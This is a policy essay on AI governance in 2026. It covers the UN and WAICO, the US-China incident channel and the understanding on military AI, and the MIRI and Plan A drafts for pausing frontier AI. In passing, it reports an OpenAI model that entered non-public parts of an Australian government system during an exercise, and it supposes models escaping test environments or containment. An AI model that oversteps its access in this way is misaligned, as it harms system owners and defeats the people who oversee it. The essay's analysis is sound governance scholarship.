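Chatham House attributes the lack of progress mainly to the two superpowers. The United States can regulate its own companies whenever it likes, so it gains little from letting an international body do it. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. That seems only partly right, because Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all published weights. Access to training data, methods and unreleased models would be harder for Beijing to accept, and American companies would probably object too.

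International bodies also have far less money than the companies they might supervise. The EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest data-centre companies would spend $527 billion in 2026, which is more than the EU's sum every day. The British government gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major developers spend in a week. A pause agreement would need far fewer staff if it limited only the largest training runs, but they would still have to understand systems built by companies that can pay them much more.

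The UN usually works by consensus, so its texts tend to contain only what its least enthusiastic members will accept. It is also short of money, and its members disagree about how much AI matters. Chatham House suspects that durable governance will come only in response to a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than cooperation. The July hack, a small test of this idea, led employees and executives to ask for an international effort, but it did not lead to new powers for any international body. A larger crisis might produce such powers, or it might make each government more anxious to control the technology on its own.

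### The case for starting with science and standards

Defenders of the existing bodies reply that shared science, standards and contacts have to come before binding limits. Chatham House has published a version of this argument too. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) accepts that the UN cannot bind the United States or China. It recommends starting with technical work that countries can do while political tension is high. At the Geneva meeting, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would include:

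- common definitions of terms
- comparable categories of risk
- consistent documentation
- incident reports that different countries can exchange
- tests that work in several languages.

Governments need shared definitions to compare reports of AI incidents. Suppose an American company reports every case in which an AI agent leaves its test environment, while a Chinese company reports only cases that cause damage. Comparing their totals would not show which company was more careful, and each government could accuse the other of hiding accidents. Even California and New York have had to coordinate to define AI incidents the same way. An agreement to slow down AI development would depend on many such definitions, including what counts as a training run, and negotiators would save time if scientists had already settled them.

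Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, is more optimistic. He and colleagues at Cambridge analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. They found the bodies converging on similar aims, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers whose jobs change, although Turbov had expected rival camps. The methods still differ. In the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, governments rely on officials to approve an AI system before use, while ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI has affected a decision about them. Turbov regards such methods as "functionally equivalent" if both let people examine and contest the decision. On this view, countries can cooperate without adopting the same rules or waiting for a comprehensive agreement.

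This works better for consumer protection than for a race. If Thailand and Peru protect loan applicants differently, neither endangers the other. In an AI pause, each side needs to know that the other has stopped, and Washington would be unlikely to treat supervision by the Chinese Communist Party as equivalent to an inspection. The shared aims that Turbov lists also don't include limits on training, so bodies could agree on all of them without changing the race.

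There is better evidence that shared science can reach both superpowers. At a Brookings discussion in July, experts noted that the risk categories in recent international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) also appear in Chinese AI law. Tanner and colleagues' summary of the discussion doesn't name the speakers, so their expertise is hard to judge. Still, if officials in both countries already classify risks in the same way, their negotiators would have a starting point.

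The OECD adopted its AI Principles, which are also voluntary, in 2019. According to Turbov, they had become a baseline for the G20, which includes both the United States and China, by 2024. This shows that a voluntary text can spread beyond the group that wrote it. But the race between developers sped up during those five years, so agreement on principles evidently did not slow it.

Timing is the main weakness of the step-by-step approach. Even the ozone negotiators, who had an easier problem, needed two years to get from research to binding limits. The UN panel will have published only two main reports by May 2027. If Pachocki was right that developers must soon slow down, the scientific groundwork may come too late. That risk is a reason to hold political negotiations while the groundwork is being done, rather than to abandon it.

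The Brookings participants expected little from the UN unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models. That cooperation would probably have to start in direct talks between the two governments. International bodies could then supply definitions, tests and a place for other countries to join in. One participant compared the UN's best role to an orchestra conductor's, but at present the United States and China, the two most important members, rarely take part.

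### Competition over who writes the rules

WAICO may also extend the competition between states to AI rules. The American AI Action Plan treats global standards as something to be won, and WAICO is meant to align its members' technical standards. A country that adopts Chinese methods for testing AI may find Chinese models easier to approve and buy. Governments would then be competing as companies often do, when each firm wants the industry to build around its own product.

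Hárs (2026) argues in *WAICO emerges* that Beijing tends to work inside existing organisations where it can gain influence, such as the World Health Organization, and to build parallel institutions, such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where Western governments will not give up control, as at the International Monetary Fund. WAICO does not fit this pattern neatly, since there was no global AI organisation for it to rival. Hárs thinks Beijing created a new body because the United States, Europe and China disagree too much about AI for a universal one to be likely soon. He also thinks many countries stayed out of WAICO because they were cautious, which suggests that Chinese influence has limits.

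The United States has its own grouping, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Its declaration is non-binding and had 24 signatories, including the EU, after a summit in June 2026. At the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement supporting pro-growth AI policies. Chatham House treats Pax Silica and WAICO as rivals, and some of the Brookings participants feared that the two groupings together would entrench the idea of a world with two AI blocs.

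So far the blocs are loose. Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica and has signed the WAICO agreement, and Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Some Brookings participants questioned what Pax Silica has to offer, and others thought WAICO was more about optics than commitments. China's free models have probably done more for its influence than its diplomacy has. China has not abandoned the UN, however. The WAICO agreement includes promises to follow the UN Charter and support the UN's work on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier proposals, though Hárs notes that he did not explicitly endorse it.

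Competition over standards is less dangerous than competition over capability, because disagreeing about standards does not in itself make anyone lose control of an AI system. It could still make restraint harder. Two organisations competing for members have a reason to ask little of them, and neither has proposed a limit on frontier training. If Chinese and American developers get used to different tests, inspectors will also find it harder to tell whether models from the two countries have crossed the same threshold. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will develop shared standards or spread Chinese ones.

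Much depends on the countries between the United States and China. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil signed the WAICO agreement in July, four months before the American chip-licensing rule that covers all three, so the rule cannot explain why they signed. It does give them another reason to stay on good terms with Beijing. If Washington wants such countries to support American standards or help enforce a future agreement, it may have to offer them more reliable access to chips.

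## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

In 2026 the United States and China began direct talks, which the Brookings participants thought the UN's work would depend on. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and they plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. By early December their governments had agreed to keep discussing AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of the reported terms limits what a developer may train or release.

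### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China had held official talks on AI once before, under the Biden administration. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no means of verification. But both governments published it, so it is a useful standard for judging later promises.

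### A dialogue run by trade negotiators

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) finds that Washington promoted the summit's deals, while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both governments spoke of "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, which Liu calls "a mutually useful ambiguity".

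The two countries' trade negotiators now coordinate the dialogue on AI, whereas diplomacy and scientific exchange shaped the Geneva talks, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites Reuters. The trade teams already meet often, so they offer a fairly stable channel. Fudan's analysts therefore expected the talks to lean towards export controls and model governance.

If the same negotiators handle chips, tariffs and AI accidents, either side may be tempted to withhold cooperation on accidents to get something else. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. China did something similar in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

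Reuters reported in July that the first AI talks under Trump would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also predicted that the United States would tighten its controls on Chinese AI despite the talks, which it did in November.

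Bessent met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York on the weekend before the Washington summit and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Less than two weeks earlier, Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reports in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The warning and the proposal are consistent, because a government that wants to win the race still has reason to avoid an accidental conflict.

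The United States and China discussed AI as part of wider trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as "candid, in-depth and constructive". China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although they had already held one in Geneva in 2024.

### What the governments wrote down in September

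On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that this was "China's position also". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. Hours later, Xi stood next to him and called for AI to remain "always under human control".

Trump may have been more accommodating in the meeting itself. According to *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that their countries should cooperate more closely on it. Xi reportedly said that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other.

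The White House published its account of the results in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day. AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both the American and Chinese texts. They are almost identical, so negotiators had probably settled the wording together. In both, the two countries establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to set up a communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was to take place "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. The American text also calls the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese text calls it AI.

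The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese list does not mention this. Trump has told regulators to define super intelligence. If they define it more narrowly than AI, Washington and Beijing could disagree about which systems their dialogue and channel cover.

The Chinese list adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum might matter in a crisis that an AI system started, though it is not specific to AI.

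### What an alert would involve

The September texts commit the governments to create a channel but do not describe one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compared it to the Cold War's "red telephone", and that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found the same gaps in the public record. At least four matters are unspecified:

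- **What counts as an incident.** In New York Bessent spoke of incidents that affect national security. In November he spoke of "serious" incidents involving a country's models. The September texts have neither qualification.
- **Who staffs the channel.** Trade officials, soldiers and AI testers would each understand different kinds of warning, and only some of them work through the night.
- **What follows an alert.** The texts do not oblige the country that receives a warning to reply, or the country that sends one to shut down the model.
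- **How either side checks a promise.** Neither government has described a way to confirm that an alert is true, or to discover that the other side failed to send one.

A recent case shows how much depends on the first of these. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an American model entering an Australian system. If the system had been Chinese, a warning could have been very valuable, because the intrusion would have looked to Beijing like an American attack.

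Even then, Beijing would have had to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government that had attacked might also use the channel to claim the attack was an accident.

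In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. The United States and China have a harder task because "AI incident" is less clearly defined than a nuclear detonation. It could mean anything from a chatbot's bad advice to a model copying itself out of a data centre.

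The US government cannot warn China about an accident that a developer has not reported to it, so a channel between states needs rules requiring companies to report accidents to their governments. Warnings also reveal capabilities. If the United States reports that a new model has escaped its test environment, China learns that an American company has a model able to do so. A government that cares about its lead will therefore be slowest to report the incidents that reveal the most about that lead.

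A communication channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each would also be able to alert the other promptly through a direct channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes the channel as still being established, six weeks after the summit.

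The exchange of testing methods is the part of the talks closest to the work of frontier developers. But a government can learn how its rival tests models without requiring its own companies to run the tests, and the American review of new models is voluntary. The exchange was also an American expectation, and China's September list does not mention testing.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He described the agreement in at least two ways. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He later said that both sides agreed "no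 major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these promises would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while the last would cover only the start of a large operation and leave an AI system free to run it afterwards. Neither specifies what being involved requires. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a plan that an AI system drew up is involved, but has little control. By 28 November neither side had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

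BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes a stronger claim about Shenzhen, reporting that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim deserves little weight because BigGo Finance also reported that they had agreed to maintain the trade truce, whereas Reuters, in the story AsiaOne carried, expected a decision on the truce to wait until Miami.

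The terms reported so far therefore rest on very different foundations.

| Reported term | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| A dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Matching texts from both governments |
| A channel for AI incidents | Matching texts from both governments |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | A Chinese text promising to conclude one |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | The White House's account; the Chinese text keeps "AI" |
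| An exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's expectation, in a speech |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent's account, in a television interview |
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | One weak news report |

Bessent was in Shenzhen with Trump, so his account of the military understanding is probably right in outline. But the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, and both governments published it. For the new understanding to restrain anyone, the two governments will need to publish a text listing the decisions it covers.

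### Cooperation and rivalry in the same week

In September, Xi asked for looser controls. The Commerce Department instead tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when it announced new limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule took effect on the day the two presidents met.

In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). In one interview, Bessent described the military understanding as a major achievement and said it had nothing to do with competition. He said in the same interview that American developers had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

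The two governments also have different aims for the dialogue, since Washington sees it as a way to manage one rival and Beijing hopes it will help to write rules for all countries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A month later China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

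Xi's language is closer to what supporters of a pause want to hear than Trump's refusal of global rules, but it is less clear and has committed China to very little. Almost anyone can accept the phrase "human control," and neither Xi nor Wang offered in these statements to limit Chinese training runs or let in inspectors. China also has more to gain than the United States from a cooperative tone, because it is behind and wants American chips.

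### Optimists and sceptics

Some analysts thought the AI channel might be the most important result of the Washington summit, ahead of tariffs and coal, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who already know each other may well handle a crisis better than strangers. Bessent pointed out that American and Chinese leaders had never before met so often in a single year, which gives them more chances to turn vague promises into specific ones.

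Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even those. After the May summit, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, had already described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

Kreps was more doubtful about anything beyond small steps. She told ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have said that AI is valuable for global competition. She said this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

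The sceptics have the stronger argument if the aim is to slow the race. An incident channel lowers the chance that an accident leads to war, but it does not change each side's incentive to get ahead. A few honest alerts could build some trust, which would help slow the race if the two countries are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei proposed a different order to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Governments would first make small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts. This is probably the easiest of the three steps because neither side has to give anything up, but it gives them no practice at checking each other's promises.

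The first test of the dialogue was whether its November exchange would happen. After the September summit, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China was willing to continue. But on 17 November neither government had announced a date, and it is unclear whether they meant the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen to count as the exchange. They could settle the matter in Miami by naming the people who will answer messages on the channel.

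### What American voters want

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development, though the answers depend on the question. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, surveyed about 3,100 American adults in April and May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The question combined AI safety with data security, so some of the 80 percent may have been thinking mainly of data security, which is a more familiar worry.

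The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI that autumn. A combined 64 percent thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. About 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation.

Neither question asked people to choose between slowing down and staying ahead of China, the choice that Trump and Bessent put to them. Support might fall if people were told that China would continue, or rise if they were told that China would stop too. Both surveys also predate the Hugging Face hack and the executives' appeals of 2026. The surveys suggest that voters would tolerate restraint, but they are weaker evidence that voters would reward a president for negotiating it with Xi.

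The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that groups campaigning for AI safety had done well and industry groups had done badly. Transformer's main backer funds safety work, which may have influenced this finding.

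The result makes domestic rules for AI companies more likely, although Trump would still have to sign them. It is much weaker evidence about the prospects for an agreement with China. Democrats as well as Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee have backed tighter chip controls, and a member of Congress can easily want strict rules for OpenAI and no concessions to Beijing. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Trump could make a less formal agreement without a vote, but Chinese negotiators would know that his successor could abandon it just as easily.

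## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI, and the alternatives

Private researchers have drafted agreements that would limit what developers may train, which the 2026 talks did not do. The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, would halt progress towards more capable general AI, perhaps for decades, as soon as governments were willing. The draft from the AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, would let AI advance under joint American and Chinese supervision until 2035 and then pause progress for five years.

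### MIRI's limits on training, chips and research

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft of 15 articles with a commentary on each. Its main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval needed |
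| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer must report it in advance, use only approved methods, and get permission from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about four times the permitted maximum to train Kimi K2 Thinking, and that xAI used about 500 times the maximum to train Grok 4. People could keep using such models but would give up better general ones. A technical body could recover some of the lost benefits by approving larger training runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests.

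One objection is that these thresholds are arbitrary, and Scher and colleagues admit that their numbers are guesses. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compares this to approaching a cliff edge without knowing where it is. This uncertainty is a good reason to set the limit low, but it doesn't establish whether 10²⁴ is low enough or far lower than necessary.

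A limit on training also requires governments to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each member would have to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and put it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running continuously, they would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold and two years to reach the banned level. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely for permitted work, such as running existing models. The United States and China could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, so that no member could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

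The draft agreement's most unusual articles restrict research on better methods of training general-purpose models, methods of training across many small scattered clusters, and faster AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work. Scher and colleagues say they dislike these restrictions but see no alternative, because each year developers have needed only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of capability. Today, 16 chips would take two years to reach the ban's threshold. At that rate of improvement, the same chips could get the same result in a week after a little more than four years.

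Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal. The boundary would be hard to enforce, since a method invented for drug discovery might improve general models too. The restrictions could also be challenged in American courts. The United States already treats some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates free speech.

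### Who would enforce the MIRI draft, and against whom

An Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Decisions would need the consent of both. The head of the technical body could change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The council could amend the agreement without a vote by the agreement's other members.

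Such an agreement would give the American and Chinese governments a great deal of power over everyone else. France's Mistral, for example, would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train even a fairly small model. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which would be worse. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is distant, the two governments would gain lasting control over the world's computing to prevent something that might not have happened for decades.

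The draft agreement would bar members from selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside it. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, this restriction would give outsiders a reason to join. Taiwan makes most advanced chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China, so the draft's commentary suggests that Taiwan accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

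A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days. The council could then order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII would allow any member to sabotage a project to build superintelligence, seize its chips or destroy them by force, if the member had "credible evidence" of the project. The attacker would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and could not annex territory. Members would promise not to retaliate.

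Countries outside the agreement would have made no such promise, so enforcement could start a war. The precedents in the commentary include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these cases are a poor guide to what would happen if India or Russia stayed out, and no guide to a violation by the United States or China. The council needs consensus, so either of those two could block a ruling against itself, or even a surprise inspection on its own soil. Both governments might insist on that veto, but it would make the agreement weakest against the two countries most able to break it.

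Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and suggest how states could work up to it from much smaller steps. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals and elections. In the second, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of the largest training runs. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, although neither has publicly made the first-stage promise.

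Delay could also undermine the draft, which regulates training much more strictly than use on the assumption that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research. According to its commentary, once a model can do much to advance that research, governments must also control how people run it. By February 2026, Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its newest models had this ability, so the draft's rules on use may be too weak.

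### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". It is a year-by-year story with technical supplements rather than a treaty text. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, summarises its timetable:

- **2029:** The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence.
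- **2035:** They pause frontier development at the level of top human experts.
- **2040:** Development restarts.

In the project's scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the agreement. During the pause, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited clusters. AI research is visible to others.

Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote a small part of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how the two countries would reach that point. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres where each side could send auditors. The project expects to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, under a capability ceiling that both governments would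 raise together.

During the pause, developers would run enormous numbers of expert-level models inside guarded data centres and have them research alignment. The plan relies on containing these models, so they would not need to be trustworthy. For example, the data centres' connections could be so limited that copying a model out would take decades. If researchers became very sure that AI was aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Many people who would welcome a pause would probably not accept giving AI that authority.

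Alexander gives several reasons not to pause for much longer. Agreements between rivals tend to collapse eventually, and a hidden project using the missing 1.5 percent of chips could become dangerous after a decade or so. Better chips and algorithms might also let small laboratories train models that need a giant data centre today. (Whether even a five-year pause could last is a question that Gan's model addresses.)

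Plan A answers the objection that restraint would sacrifice AI's benefits by arguing that most of them would arrive before superintelligence. In its scenario, supervised AI makes the economy grow so fast that each American receives a dividend of $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices. These figures are extremely speculative, but the more modest claim that expert-level AI would bring large benefits without superintelligence is easier to accept.

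### Objections to Plan A

Plan A describes in detail how each country would watch the other, but says much less about how they would settle disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, illustrates this with an episode from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents "bargain and threaten" by telephone until Xi gives way. The critique objects that international agreements are supposed to provide something better than this. Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present one. Even if that is true, a government would want to know how disagreements would be settled before it signed.

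It would have even more reason to want this information because of how Plan A deters cheating. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", each country could destroy the other's AI hardware if it were willing to lose its own. According to the critique, a country less dependent on AI might use this power to win an unrelated dispute.

Forethought, a research organisation, raises a different danger in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A lets the number of chips grow, so if the agreement failed, the race that followed would have far more compute available than if there had been no agreement. This adds little risk if extinction is almost certain without an agreement, but if that risk is nearer 10 percent, a failed agreement could make things much worse. Plan A's remedy is to destroy the chips, so it depends on leaders being willing to wreck much of their own economy at the right moment.

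The plan also seriously threatens privacy, because monitors could read most of what people asked AI systems to do. By the critique's figures, data centres that had to delete users' requests could hold at most 100,000 H100-equivalents of compute, one-millionth of the 100 billion that data centres without this protection could hold. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under the other likely outcomes, and that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of compute were private. If it would, the plan should include that larger share.

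Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which Chinese developers have used to win customers abroad. According to the critique, Beijing probably wouldn't want such an invasive agreement unless it expected to lose the race. Kokotajlo answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement, so a smaller gap would make Beijing less eager and Washington more eager.

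Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A puts its own chance of happening at only 5 to 20 percent, and the risk of a catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does happen.

### When a pause should end

A pause could end before anyone has made AI safe, or continue long after it has served its purpose. In a July 2026 paper on exit conditions, Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap. The question is hard partly because the members may have joined for different reasons. A government that feared rogue AI might be satisfied while one that feared mass unemployment was not.

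Finke judges possible conditions by four objectives. Finke ranks accuracy first, meaning how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen. Second is sovereignty, meaning a government's freedom to change its mind. Third is verifiability, meaning how easily all sides can tell that the condition has been met. Fourth is precedent in earlier treaties.

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
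|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limits | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
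| Leaving the condition to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings look generous. An absence of incidents gets "medium" for accuracy, although Finke notes that someone who wanted to prolong the agreement could cause incidents on purpose, and that safe use of weak models proves little about strong ones. Progress in safety is the most accurate condition but also easy to misjudge. Finke describes a case in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and none of them got it to give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. An agreement that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early.

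Finke therefore recommends giving a new organisation five years to propose the condition, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the proposal, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. This approach is sensible given how little anyone knows about making advanced AI safe, and it does well on sovereignty, but it postpones the question of accuracy, which Finke considers the most important objective.

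The proposals also differ in what happens if the members disagree. Finke's pause can be extended only by agreement, so a government that wanted to race could refuse, and the pause might end too soon. MIRI's draft has no end date and either superpower can veto a relaxation, so the pause might never end. A country could withdraw, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it resumed prohibited work. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the ban once alignment research has had several years of success and experts agree that its methods work, but these conditions appear only in their commentary. Putting them in the treaty would make an endless pause less likely.

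### Narrow red lines

Governments could instead draw red lines, banning a few specific uses or capabilities and leaving the rest of AI development alone. Amodei, for example, has proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Finke's examples of capability red lines are AI that can copy itself without human help, carry out cyberattacks above a certain level, or do a large share of today's mental work.

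Red lines are attractive because they require little sacrifice and no exit condition, since they prohibit the danger itself rather than a stand-in for it such as compute. They would also be easier to agree on. But a red line on use does not stop developers from training a model that could cross it, and tests usually reveal a forbidden capability only after training. By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the company's critical level for cyber capability, the model already existed. Under a treaty with a red line at that level, the violation would have happened before anyone could report it.

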